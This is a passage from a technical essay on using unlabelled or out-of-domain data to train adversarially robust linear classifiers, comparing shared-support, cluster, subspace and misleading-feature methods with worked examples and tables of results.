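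According to the formulas, when r = 1/2, one labelled input is as informative as four unlabelled inputs. So 1,000 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled inputs are equally informative, and combining them could roughly halve the excess error. If one source is much more informative than the other, the gain from combining them is close to zero.

Even a constant-factor gain can matter in practice. Țifrea and colleagues tested a weighted average of the labelled and unlabelled estimates. In two-dimensional Gaussian simulations with 20 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled inputs, the average had a lower error than either estimate alone at every signal strength they tried, with the largest gains at moderate strengths. It also improved on both estimates on real data (five tabular data sets and five pairs of handwritten digits), and self-training could too.

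These gains rely on the unlabelled inputs containing information about μ itself. Inputs from another domain that shares only the support of μ don't provide a second estimate of μ. When μ is dense, its support contains all d coordinates, so knowing the support doesn't let the learner discard any of them.

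## What happens when the supports match only in part?

The theorem on shared supports assumes that the two domains have exactly the same support, and Deng and colleagues don't analyse what happens when the supports differ. The list of coordinates taken from the unlabelled domain can then omit some that separate the labelled classes or include some that don't. Both errors can also occur when there are too few unlabelled inputs to estimate the support well. More labels gradually remove the harm from extra coordinates, but they can't restore the information in coordinates that the algorithm has deleted.

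### Missing coordinates

Suppose the s useful entries of μ all have the same size m, which is larger than ε, and the list contains a fraction ρ of them and nothing else. With plenty of labels, the classifier gives equal weight to the ρs coordinates it keeps. If each weight is 1, the margin under attack has mean ρs(m − ε) and standard deviation σ√(ρs), so

robust error = Q(√ρ · √s(m − ε)/σ).

Omissions therefore shrink the best achievable margin, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of √ρ. The table applies this to the running example, where d = 10,000, μ has 100 entries equal to 1, σ² = 10 and ε = 0.5.

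| Share of the support kept | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.08% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 25% | 5.7% | 21% |
| none | 50% | 50% |

Losing a tenth of the support does little damage, but losing half more than doubles the robust error, however many labels there are.

When the entries differ in size, which coordinates are missing matters more than how many. With the best robust weights, the square of the margin in standard deviations is the sum of (|μⱼ| − ε)²/σ² over the kept coordinates with |μⱼ| above ε. For the cats in the first section, with μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5) and ε = σ = 1, omitting the third coordinate doesn't change the lowest possible robust error, because the adversary can erase that coordinate's signal. Omitting the second raises the error from 2.2% to 2.3%, and omitting the first raises it to 42%.

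### Extra coordinates

As before, the attack exploits the stray weight on each useless coordinate, which lowers the margin by about 0.8εσ/√n. Together, k such coordinates lower it by about 0.8kεσ/√n. This drop goes to zero as the number of labels n grows, but if k doubles, it takes four times as many labels to keep the drop the same.

A learner can avoid most of this penalty by using the labels to prune the list. The labelled-only learner in the last section kept the 100 coordinates with the largest labelled averages out of all 10,000. The same rule works on a shorter list. If a list of length L contains the whole support, finding exactly the right coordinates takes about 8σ² ln L labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows slowly with the length of the list, from 470 for a list of 350 to 740 for all 10,000.

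### A short list or a long one?

Estimating a support involves a trade-off between missing useful coordinates and including useless ones. Suppose we have only 3,000 unlabelled inputs and pick coordinates by their sample variance, where the true variance is 11 in useful coordinates and 10 in the rest. A cut-off of 11 keeps about 50 useful coordinates and one useless one. A cut-off of 10.5 keeps about 96 useful coordinates and about 270 useless ones. The next table gives the robust error for rounded versions of these two lists and for the exact support.

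| List | 40 labels | 80 labels | 160 labels | 640 labels | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 useful | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 50 useful | 16% | 15% | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| 100 useful and 250 useless, all used | 50% | 35% | 24% | 12% | 5.7% |
| 100 useful and 250 useless, pruned to 100 | 24% | 12% | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.7% |

The long list is the safer choice if there are enough labels to prune it. With 40 labels the short list is better, but with 80 the pruned long list is. Without pruning, as in the algorithm of Deng and colleagues, the long list needs about 500 labels to match the short list.

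Using the short list can also be worse than using no list. With 160 labels, the labelled-only learner and the learner restricted to the short list both have a robust error of 14%. With 240 labels, the labelled-only learner's error falls to 8.1%, while the restricted learner's stays at about 14%.

If the two domains have 100 useful coordinates each but share only 50, a perfect estimate of the unlabelled domain's support contains 50 coordinates that are useful in the labelled domain and 50 that aren't. The robust error is then 29% with 40 labels and 20% with 160, and it never falls below 13%. A looser cut-off can't recover the 50 missing coordinates, because the unlabelled classes don't differ in them.

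### Coordinates that are weak in the unlabelled domain

Even when two domains have exactly the same support, the resulting list of useful coordinates can omit some, because a coordinate where the unlabelled class means differ too little may look the same as noise. The theorem rules this out by requiring a minimum difference between those means in every useful coordinate.

Whether we detect a coordinate depends on μ̃ⱼ, but how much missing it hurts the classifier depends on μⱼ. If both domains had the same means, the coordinates we missed would be the weak ones, which the attack might erase anyway. When the means differ, a coordinate that hardly separates the dogs may be the best one for separating the cats.

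Suppose half of the useful entries of μ̃ are ±1 and the other half are ±½, while the useful entries of μ all stay at 1. The weak coordinates, those with entries of ±½, have a variance of 10.25 in the unlabelled domain. With 18,000 unlabelled inputs, a cut-off of 10.5 recovered the whole support when every useful entry was ±1, but it now misses nearly all of the 50 weak coordinates. The best possible robust error rises from 5.7% to 13%. Recovering the weak coordinates by their variance would take about 16 times as many inputs, because halving μ̃ⱼ divides the extra variance by four and the standard error shrinks only as 1/√N.

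Using several unlabelled domains can help, since a coordinate that is weak in one may be strong in another. If the lists from three domains each miss half of the support independently, their union misses only an eighth, and the best possible robust error is 7.0%. The union also includes the useless coordinates from all three lists, so we again have to use the labels to remove them.

### When forcing a common support backfires

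Statisticians have studied partial overlap most precisely in linear regression, which predicts a number from d features, when only s of the features have nonzero coefficients. *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions* (Negahban and Wainwright, 2009) compares two ways of finding the supports of two such regressions. Each regression has n examples, and the two supports share a fraction a of their s features. Every example is labelled with the number to be predicted, and there is no adversary.

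The two regressions can be fitted separately with the Lasso, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. They can also be fitted jointly, with a penalty on only the larger of the two absolute coefficients for each feature. Once one regression uses a feature, the other can give it a coefficient of up to the same absolute size without increasing the penalty, so the joint penalty favours a common support.

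For independent standard Gaussian features, Negahban and Wainwright found the sample size at which each method switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success:

- separate fits need n to exceed 2s·ln(d − s);
- the joint fit needs n to exceed (4 − 3a)s·ln(d − (2 − a)s), if the shared coefficients have nearly equal absolute values in the two regressions.

When s is small compared with d, the logarithms are almost equal, so the joint fit needs fewer examples than separate fits only if a is above 2/3. For d = 10,000 and s = 100, separate fits need about 1,840 examples per regression. The joint fit needs about 920 if the supports are identical and 3,680 if they don't overlap. In simulations with 128 to 512 features, the fits went from failing to succeeding close to the predicted sample sizes.

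The proof shows where 4 − 3a comes from. The penalty pulls the coefficients of relevant features towards zero, which leaves part of their effect unexplained. Irrelevant features correlate with this remainder by chance, and any feature whose correlation outweighs its penalty enters the fit. The number of examples needed to keep all irrelevant features out is proportional to the sum of the squared pulls. In a separate fit, each relevant feature has a pull of 1, so the sum is s and the threshold is approximately 2s·ln d.

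The joint penalty helps when a shared feature has equally large coefficients in both regressions, because the two coefficients split a single pull into halves, whose squares sum to 1/2 instead of 2. It hurts because the regressions also share a single penalty on each irrelevant feature, so chance correlations in both count towards the same limit. This doubles the influence of the squared pulls. With a·s shared features and 2(1 − a)s features that only one regression uses, the threshold becomes 2·[a·s/2 + 2(1 − a)s]·ln d = (4 − 3a)s·ln d.

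If the shared coefficients differ in size by more than λ, the penalty pulls only on the larger one. Negahban and Wainwright prove that the joint method then fails to recover the two supports whenever n is below about (4 − 2a)s·ln d. The joint method is therefore worse than separate fits at every overlap below 100%, and no better at 100%.

Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi (2011), in *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression*, avoid choosing between joint and separate fits by writing each coefficient as a sum of two parts. They apply the joint penalty to one part, which can capture shared features, and the ordinary Lasso penalty to the other, which can capture features that only one regression uses. When shared coefficients have nearly equal sizes, the threshold is (2 − a)s·ln(d − (2 − a)s). The table gives all the thresholds in multiples of s·ln d, for small s/d.

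| Overlap | Separate fits | Joint, equal sizes | Joint, unequal sizes (at least) | Two-part model, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two-part model is better than both alternatives at every partial overlap, and matches the better one at each end.

The limit of 2/3 doesn't apply to the algorithm of Deng and colleagues, which never compares the sizes of coefficients across domains, so differences in size don't harm its performance. But it deletes every coordinate not on the list, whereas the joint fit can still use a feature that matters in only one regression. With enough examples, the joint fit recovers from any mismatch.

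### Treating the list as a hint

A milder way to use a list is to make the listed coordinates easier to select without forbidding the others. Friedlander, Mansour and colleagues (2010) analyse this in *Recovering Compressively Sampled Signals Using Partial Support Information* for compressed sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Among the signals that fit the measurements, the standard method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. They multiply the listed entries in that sum by a weight ω between 0 and 1, so nonzero values there add less to the sum.

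Their error bound depends on the list through one factor. If the true support has k entries and the list makes e errors, counting both omissions and false inclusions, the factor is

ω + (1 − ω)√(e/k).

A smaller factor gives a better guarantee, and the factor is 1 without a list. An empty list omits all k entries, so it has e = k. A list therefore improves the guarantee only if it makes fewer than k errors, which happens exactly when more than half of its entries are correct. With ω = 0, a list with e = 1.5k has a factor of 1.22. Setting ω to 1/2 halves the harm and gives 1.11, but it also halves the benefit of a good list. In experiments, nonzero weights sometimes gave better reconstructions even when most of the list was correct.

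The list of 50 useful coordinates in the running example is correct but incomplete. Used as a hint, it can only improve the guarantee of Friedlander and colleagues, but used as a strict filter, it keeps the classifier's robust error at or above 13%. To use it as a hint in classification, we keep all 50 listed coordinates and add the 50 others with the largest labelled averages. By my calculation, this gives a robust error of 11% with 160 labels, compared with 14% for either the strict filter or no list. With 640 labels, the hint gives an error of 5.8%, so the omissions no longer matter.

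### Checking on held-out labels

The most direct safeguard is to hold out some labelled examples, train one classifier with the list and one without it, and keep the one that does better on the held-out examples. The same check can show whether pseudo-labels from a distant domain have done harm.

The comparison has to use robust error, because ordinary error gives the opposite ranking. With 40 training labels, the unpruned long list has an ordinary error of 1.0% and the short list has 2.3%, but under attack the errors are 50% and 16%. For a linear classifier, robust error is as easy to measure as ordinary error, because an attack succeeds exactly when the margin y(w·x) is at most ε‖w‖₁.

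A small held-out set is enough to detect only large differences in error rate. With 40 held-out labels, the gap between 16% and 50% is more than three standard errors. The gap between 7.5% and 14% would need about 180 labels to reach two standard errors, if the two classifiers made their mistakes independently. That is more than the 160 training labels that produced those error rates.

Omissions are sometimes easier to detect by training a classifier on only the coordinates that the list excludes. If the list is complete, those coordinates carry no information about the label, and the classifier does no better than chance. With the short list and 160 training labels, a plain average over the other 9,950 coordinates has an ordinary error of only 27%. Forty held-out labels would usually be enough to distinguish this from 50%. The test works because achieving ordinary accuracy takes far fewer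 labels than achieving robust accuracy, but it misses small omissions. If only 10 useful coordinates were missing, the ordinary error would be 45%.

### Combining classifiers instead of choosing one

With several outside domains, it may be unclear which of them to use. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, address this for a target regression with n₀ labelled examples and K labelled auxiliary data sets, of which an unknown number are useful. Their method, Trans-Lasso, works as follows:

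1. Split the target examples into two halves.
2. Use the first half to rank the auxiliary data sets by how much they appear to differ from the target.
3. Fit one candidate without auxiliary data, one with the closest data set, one with the two closest, and so on. Each fit pools the chosen data and then uses the target examples to correct the resulting bias.
4. Use the second half to choose a weighted average of the candidates that predicts well.

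The first candidate is an ordinary Lasso on the target data, which limits the damage that bad auxiliary data can do. Li and colleagues prove that, however misleading the auxiliary data are, the squared prediction error is at most that of the best candidate plus a term of order (log L)/n₀, where L is the number of candidates apart from the first. Ranking the K auxiliary data sets keeps L close to K. Trying every subset instead would make L equal to 2^K and increase the extra term to order K/n₀.

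Deng and colleagues suggest this kind of aggregation for cases where nobody knows how similar the domains are, but they don't develop it. The candidates could be classifiers trained with no list, a short list and a long list. Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply directly, because it concerns squared error in regression.

In the two-Gaussian model, averaging classifiers is fairly safe even under attack. If each candidate's weights are scaled to length 1, the averaged weights have length at most 1, and the adversary's effect on the averaged classifier, ε‖w‖₁, is at most the average of its effects on the candidates. Therefore, as long as the candidates' margins under attack are positive on average, the averaged classifier's margin, measured in standard deviations, is at least the average of theirs. It can be larger because noise in different candidates partly cancels. In the running example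 with 160 labels, the short-list classifier and the labelled-only classifier each have a robust error of 14%, and an equal mixture of the two has about 12%.

### Outlier domains and partly shared features

*Unsupervised Multi-task and Transfer Learning on Gaussian Mixture Models* (Tian, Weng and Feng, 2022) uses only unlabelled data, whereas Li and colleagues need labels in every auxiliary data set. Its version of EM clusters several two-Gaussian domains at once, a small fraction of which may contain arbitrary data. The algorithm estimates a common centre for the domains' parameters and penalises each domain's distance from it. The penalty is proportional to the distance rather than its square, which limits how far an outlier domain can pull the centre.

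If the true parameters are within a distance h of a common centre, h contributes to the error bound only through terms of the form

min{h, √((d + log K)/n)},

where K is the number of domains and n is the number of inputs in the domain. When h is small, the domains help one another. When h is large, the second expression takes over, which is close to the error from clustering that domain alone. In their transfer version, which has a single target domain, Tian and colleagues cap the effect of outlier domains in the same way.

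However, they define similarity as closeness of the parameters, so two domains with the same support but opposite signs may count as very different. Their method also has to match clusters across domains, since each domain's two clusters come in no particular order. A method that uses only supports can skip this step. Their theory requires more inputs than coordinates in each domain and doesn't cover attacks, so a similar guarantee for partly shared supports would need a new proof.

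Methods for partly shared features are more developed in regression. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsity Pattern Heterogeneity* (2022) compares estimators that force a common support with ones that let supports vary between tasks. *AdaTrans* (2024) sets the amount of transfer separately for each feature, because one source can be informative about some features and misleading about others. *Beyond Source-Level Transfer* (2026) selects and weights individual source observations, because accepting or rejecting a whole source can waste useful information.

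All of these methods assume that each feature means the same thing in both domains. *Cross-Semantic Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) drops that assumption and compares every target coefficient with every source coefficient, so the estimate of a target coefficient can draw on source coefficients in other positions. This matters for images because two collections could share many visual features and still have supports that hardly overlap pixel by pixel.

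## What else can two domains share besides a support?

A shared support is too strict an assumption for many pairs of domains, but researchers have studied looser kinds of shared structure. The domains may have clusters in similar places, their class means may lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, or the same features may mislead a classifier in both. The best way to use the second domain depends on which structure the two share, and a method designed for one kind can make the classifier worse when the domains share another.

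### Clusters: keeping the boundary out of crowded regions

If each class forms a cluster, a good boundary runs through the thinly populated region between clusters. Unlabelled inputs show where the clusters are. *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier on an objective with one term for the labelled examples and another that keeps the boundary away from unlabelled inputs.

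Both terms imagine an adversary who may move an input any distance but has to pay for it. In the labelled term, the price is γ per unit of distance and a wrong prediction is worth 1. If an input lies on the correct side at distance t from the boundary, pushing it across earns the adversary 1 − γt, when that is positive. For a linear classifier with weights of length 1, t is just the margin, so

labelled loss = 1 − γ·y(w·x), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

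The unlabelled term takes the classifier's current prediction as the label and charges the adversary for the square of the distance:

unlabelled loss = 1 − γ′·(w·x̃)², or 0 if this is negative.

The objective is the average labelled loss plus λ times the average unlabelled loss. The second term penalises every unlabelled input within 1/√γ′ of the boundary. An input on the boundary adds a full unit of loss, and one further away than 1/√γ′ adds nothing. This term squares w·x̃, so it doesn't depend on which cluster belongs to which class.

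The best w depends on the width of the zone. If the zone contains nearly all the inputs, the average loss is smallest when w·x̃ varies as much as possible, so the best w is the first principal component of the unlabelled inputs, which Zhai and colleagues also used. If the zone is narrow, only the inputs close to the boundary count. Suppose the clusters are centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the first coordinate and 5 in the second. With a wide zone, the method chooses the second coordinate, which varies most but is unrelated to the class. With a narrow zone, it chooses the first, because inputs are about 300 times denser along a boundary through the middle of the second coordinate than along one through the middle of the first. Saberi and colleagues use a wide zone in their theorems for noise that is equal in all directions, and choose the width differently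 when it isn't.

### How much do the clusters save?

The theorems measure the difference between the domains by α, the Wasserstein distance between their input distributions, ignoring labels. Let

A = α(‖μ‖² + σ²) + √(d/N).

Ignoring constants and confidence terms, the average robust loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most γ√(dA/n) + 1/√n with high probability. Without unlabelled data, the first term would be γ√(d/n). The unlabelled inputs rule out most directions for w, and the labelled examples are needed only to choose among the rest, so a small A has the same effect as a smaller d.

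The bound on ordinary error follows from this one. The labelled loss treats a correct prediction with a thin margin as partly wrong, which overstates the ordinary error by an amount of order 1/γ. A large γ reduces this overstatement but increases γ√(dA/n). The best compromise gives an excess ordinary error of order

(dA/n)^(1/4) + 1/√n.

Saberi and colleagues compare this with √(d/n), the standard bound for linear classifiers trained on labels alone. Their bound is smaller if α is at most of order d/n and N is at least of order n²/d. If α stays fixed while N grows, A can't fall below α(‖μ‖² + σ²), so removing the remaining error takes more labels rather than more unlabelled inputs. The bound then falls only as n^(−1/4), and the labelled-only bound is smaller once n exceeds order d/α.

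The comparison with √(d/n) favours the method, because that rate has to hold for every distribution. Plain averaging of labelled examples does much better in the two-Gaussian model. Țifrea and colleagues' rate for labelled data alone is of order d/n when the class separation is fixed. With 200 coordinates, 10,000 labels and σ close to the length of μ, √(d/n) is 0.14, but the excess error of averaging is about 0.003. The new bound would need α below order (d/n)³ and N above order n⁶/d⁵ to improve on averaging. With ten labels per coordinate, that means a million unlabelled inputs per coordinate instead of a hundred.

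Saberi and colleagues also show that the number of labels doesn't depend on d when α is at most of order 1/d and N is at least of order d³, which is a trillion for 10,000 coordinates.

### Tests of the cluster method

The method works far better than these bounds suggest. Saberi and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes in 200 dimensions, with μ of length 1. For the shifted domain they added a random vector of length 0.5 to μ. The table gives ordinary accuracy.

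| Labels | Labels only | With 10,000 same-domain inputs | With 10,000 shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| 20 | 62% | 82% | 80% |
| 40 | 65% | 82% | 80% |

With 10,000 labels and no unlabelled inputs, accuracy was 83%, which implies that σ is close to 1. A classifier with weights exactly along μ̃ would then be right about 81% of the time, so more shifted inputs could have raised accuracy only slightly.

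The classes here overlap too heavily for pseudo-labels to work well. If the classes were well separated, pseudo-labels should work at this relative mean shift, which is only 0.22. A first classifier trained on 10 labels gets about 40% of its pseudo-labels wrong, and the noise from these errors outweighs the signal. One round of pseudo-labelling would raise accuracy only to about 64%, however many unlabelled inputs it used. The cluster method avoids this problem because it doesn't treat a first classifier's predictions as labels.

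The results for small numbers of unlabelled inputs are harder to believe. Ten labelled and ten unlabelled inputs gave 63%, slightly more than the 62% from twenty labelled ones, although removing labels can't add information. Chance may explain the one-point gap, and so may the tuning, because Saberi and colleagues chose γ, γ′ and λ by accuracy on a validation set whose labels aren't counted in the 10, 20 or 40.

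Another test of the method used microscope images of tissue. The classifier had to sort colon tissue into tumour and normal, using labelled images of colon tissue and unlabelled images of lymph nodes. An existing network first turned every image into a list of 1,024 features. With 50 labels, adding 3,000 lymph-node images raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, the same as with 300 labels alone. With 25 labels, adding 2,000 unlabelled images raised it from 78% to 81%, and with 300 labels, adding 8,000 raised it from 87% to 90%. Using 32,000 labels gave 94%.

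None of these experiments measures accuracy under attack. In the extended 2026 journal version, which has the same title, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues write that their aim "is not to learn a robust model or to quantify robustness". They include an adversary in their objective to improve ordinary accuracy.

The robust bound is still of some use for attacks that change each coordinate by up to ε, since such a change has a length of at most ε√d. With γ = 1/(2ε√d), every input that the attack can flip has a robust loss of at least one half, so the robust error is at most twice the average robust loss. In the earlier example with d = 10,000, μ = 1 in every coordinate, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, this guarantees a robust error below 5% for the best classifier. But the bound can't take advantage of sparsity, because it is based on overall length. If only 100 entries of μ are nonzero, μ has length 10 and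 the bound still has to allow for changes of length 50. It then gives no guarantee, although the best classifier's robust error is 5.7% when σ² = 10.

The 2023 proof treats the penalty on unlabelled inputs as equivalent to an upper limit on their average loss. The two can differ when the problem isn't convex, so the journal version builds the limit into the definition. It also discusses clusters that aren't centred at zero. If the classes are equally frequent, subtracting the average input corrects this, which would repair the earlier example of a second domain with brighter lighting. If the classes are unequal in size, the average no longer lies midway between the clusters, and the analysis becomes harder.

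### A common subspace

A shared support restricts the class means of several domains to a subspace spanned by a few coordinate axes. The means may instead lie in a subspace that is tilted relative to the axes, so that every mean is dense but all of them combine the same few patterns. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*.

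Their model has T source tasks and one target task, each with two classes centred at μₜ and −μₜ. Every mean has the form μₜ = Baₜ, where the r columns of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1. All tasks share B, and each has its own aₜ. If r is small, a learner who knows B has only r numbers to estimate for the target. The method has three steps:

1. For each source task, multiply the inputs by their labels, average them and scale the result to length 1.
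2. Put these T vectors side by side in a matrix and find the r directions that capture most of their variation, by singular value decomposition. These directions estimate the subspace.
3. Project the target's labelled examples onto the subspace and average them to get the classifier's weights.

The theorem bounds the average margin that the classifier gives up compared with the best weights of length 1. Let each source have at least m labelled examples and the target n. Up to constants, the loss is at most

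√((r + log m)/n) + r√(d/(mT)).

The first term is the error in estimating the target's r numbers, and the second is the error in estimating the subspace. Without sources, the bound is √(d/n). So if the sources have plenty of data, the number of target labels needed grows with r instead of d. Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(rd/(mT)) on the subspace error, so no method can estimate the subspace much faster without further assumptions.

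For example, suppose d = 10,000, r = 5, σ = 1 and the target mean has length 3. Averaging 20 labelled examples over all coordinates gives an ordinary error of about 35%. Averaging them within the correct subspace gives 0.15%, close to the lowest possible error of 0.13%.

This theorem concerns ordinary risk, with no attack on the target, but a known subspace would also help under attack. In the earlier dense example with σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, knowing the support doesn't help, and the averaging classifier trained on one labelled example has a robust error above 99.9%. If μ lies in a known five-dimensional subspace that isn't concentrated on a few coordinates, projecting onto that subspace reduces the noise in each weight from 6 to about 0.13. One labelled example then gives a robust error below one in a trillion.

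The basic method requires labels in every source task, but in this model they are unnecessary. The first principal component of an unlabelled two-Gaussian domain gives its mean up to a sign, and reversing a vector's sign doesn't change the subspace it spans. With enough inputs, one could therefore replace step 1 by computing the first principal component of each domain. But one unlabelled domain gives only one direction, so recovering an r-dimensional subspace requires at least r domains.

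### When the sources don't cover the subspace

The sources also have to satisfy the task-diversity condition, which requires the scaled vectors aₜ to cover all r directions about evenly. If no source uses a direction that matters for the target, step 2 won't find it, step 3 will delete it, and more target labels can't restore it. In the last example with a mean of length 3, if the target mean is at 60° to the learned subspace, projection halves its length and raises the lowest possible ordinary error from 0.13% to 6.7%.

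The theorem assumes that the target mean lies exactly in the common subspace. As with an incomplete support, a safer method would shrink the part of the weights outside the subspace without setting that part to zero.

### What attacks on the sources add

Deng and colleagues mainly ask why adversarial training on the source tasks helps in the target task. Their answer depends on the type of attack. If the adversary changes each coordinate by up to ε, training against the attack soft-thresholds each source's average by ε. This removes small entries, most of which are noise when the means are sparse. To filter out this noise, ε should be a little larger than √(log d/m), whatever attack the final classifier will face. The theorem gives no upper limit on ε, but there must be one, since a value above every entry would set all the weights to zero.

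With sparse means, the bound on the subspace error changes from order r√(d/(mT)) to order r·s·log(T + d)/√(mT), apart from a term that doesn't depend on d or s. For d = 10,000 and T = 100, the logarithm is about 9, so if we ignore constants, the new bound is smaller only when s is 10 or less.

Read literally, the sparsity assumption also conflicts with the assumption that the sources share a subspace. Each source's nonzero entries are drawn at random, so when s = 10, two sources share a nonzero coordinate only about 1% of the time, and nearly every one of 100 sources has a nonzero coordinate that no other source has. The sources are then linearly independent, but the theorem requires them to lie in a subspace of at most T/2 dimensions. The conflict disappears if all the sources have the same support. One could then use thresholding to find the support and unshrunk averages to find the subspace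 within it, and s would replace d in the original bound.

Training against an adversary with a limit on overall length sets a source's weights to zero if the length of the source's average is below ε, and otherwise leaves their direction unchanged. This helps when some sources have much stronger signals than others, because Step 1 scales every average to length 1, so a weak source counts as much as a strong one although its direction is much noisier. Dropping the weak sources reduces the subspace error by a factor equal to the strength of the strong ones, if the strong ones still cover all r directions.

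Some of the source data can be pseudo-labelled inputs, and the theorem then replaces m with the number of unlabelled inputs per source. But the theorem still requires strong signals and order d + T labels in each source, so that almost all pseudo-labels are correct.

In the experiments, the source was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the target was CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The team trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet, with or without pseudo-labels for the rest, and then retrained only its last layer on the target. The table gives ordinary accuracy on the target.

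| Target | Training on ImageNet | Labels only | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 62.6% | 69.5% |

Pseudo-labels added 5 to 7 points and adversarial training added 9 to 12, so neither made the other redundant. These figures don't show whether the retrained classifiers withstand attacks.

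### Features that mislead in both domains

Two domains can also share features that a classifier should ignore. These features go with the label often enough to help on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can easily change them. Fine texture may be an example. If unrelated images contain the same features, training on those images can teach the classifier not to respond to the features.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, give every unrelated image the same target, in which all classes are equally likely. Each training batch is half labelled images and half unrelated ones. In adversarial training, they apply the attack to both halves. The method uses no pseudo-labels, so it avoids the errors that incorrect ones would introduce.

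For two classes and a linear classifier with score w·x̃, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) with a target of one half is

log(2 cosh(w·x̃/2)) ≈ log 2 + (w·x̃)²/8.

The loss on the unrelated inputs is smallest when their score is zero, so training pulls them onto the decision boundary. A feature that varies a lot among these inputs makes the score vary too, so training shrinks its weight, while features that hardly vary keep most of theirs.

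Lee and colleagues analyse a model with one robust feature and d misleading ones. In the labelled domain, every feature's mean depends on the label. In the unrelated domain, the robust feature has mean zero and a small variance, while the misleading features vary as they do in the labelled domain, but with a different, unknown label. If a classifier starts out relying only on the misleading features, an adversarial training step on unrelated inputs reduces their weights and, on average, leaves the robust weight unchanged. Once the robust weight is positive, the step shrinks it too. If η is the strength of the misleading features and λ is how far the attack can move a feature, the gradient is λ/2 for the robust weight and (η + λ)/2 for the misleading weights. Training on labelled images therefore has to keep rebuilding the robust weight, so the balance between the labelled and unrelated halves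 of the batch matters.

These theorems describe the direction of a training step from particular starting points. Unlike the results on supports, clusters and subspaces, they don't establish how many inputs are needed or how low the error will be, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

### Results with unrelated images

Unlike the other two groups, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy under attack. Their main attacks were PGD (projected gradient descent), which adjusts an image in small steps to increase the training loss, and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. They added unrelated images to two training methods: standard adversarial training, which trains on images altered by PGD, and TRADES, which balances ordinary accuracy against the stability of predictions. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with the unrelated images.

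| Labelled images | Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard adversarial | 87.5 → 86.6% | 49.9 → 56.8% | 48.3 → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.2 → 86.8% | 55.7 → 59.7% | 52.8 → 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.8 → 63.1% | 30.2 → 34.2% | 26.9 → 27.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | standard adversarial | 82.8 → 81.9% | 48.8 → 59.0% | 48.3 → 53.8% |

The gains under PGD are two to four times as large as those under AutoAttack. PGD is the weaker attack and overstates robust accuracy, so AutoAttack gives the better estimate. On CIFAR-10 the real gain is therefore nearer to 2 points than to 7. Another experiment also suggests that PGD overstates the gain. When Lee and colleagues raised the weight on the unrelated images from 1 to 5, accuracy under PGD rose from 57.5% to 59.5%, but accuracy under CW, an attack with a different loss function, fell from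 52.7% to 51.2%. They suggest that unrelated images contain few of the features that the more selective attacks exploit. All the figures for adversarial training are also slightly too high, because Lee and colleagues recorded each model's best result on the test set during the later part of training.

Unrelated images can help even when they look nothing like the labelled ones. House numbers, cartoon characters from *The Simpsons* and photographs of fashion products each raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 3 points under PGD and about 1 point under CW. Lee and colleagues also found that unrelated images still helped when used alongside up to 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, and when added to the training method of Carmon and colleagues.

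The method works less well when useful features are scarce. On images of ten dog breeds, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the unrelated images raised accuracy under the CW attack from 14.8% to 17.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 53.6% to 48.2%. In ordinary training with all the labels, the unrelated images didn't help at that size, but at 160 by 160 pixels they raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method helps a network that has learned too many features but not one that has learned too few. They acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether a given pair of datasets will benefit.

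### The same inputs, used in opposite ways

The cluster method rewards large values of (w·x̃)² on unlabelled inputs, while the method of Lee and colleagues penalises them. Which method is right depends on whether the variation in the second domain reflects the classes of the first.

The cats from the first section illustrate this, with μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5) and ε = σ = 1. With enough labels and no unlabelled data, the robust error is 3.3%. The next table shows how three kinds of second domain would change that error if each method relied on the unlabelled inputs as heavily as it can. The cluster method uses weights that point along μ̃ and takes their sign from the labels. The algorithm of Deng and colleagues that relies on a shared support uses the weights of μ on the coordinates where μ̃ isn't zero. The method of Lee and colleagues uses the weights whose scores vary least on the unlabelled inputs,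 among all those with the same average margin on the cats. The calculation for this last method leaves out the attack during training.

| Mean of the unlabelled domain, μ̃ | Shared clusters | Shared support | Misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0), much like the cats | 2.5% | 2.7% | 35% |
| (−2, 1, 3), the dogs | 76% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| (0, 0, 5), a feature the attack can erase | 69% | 69% | 2.7% |

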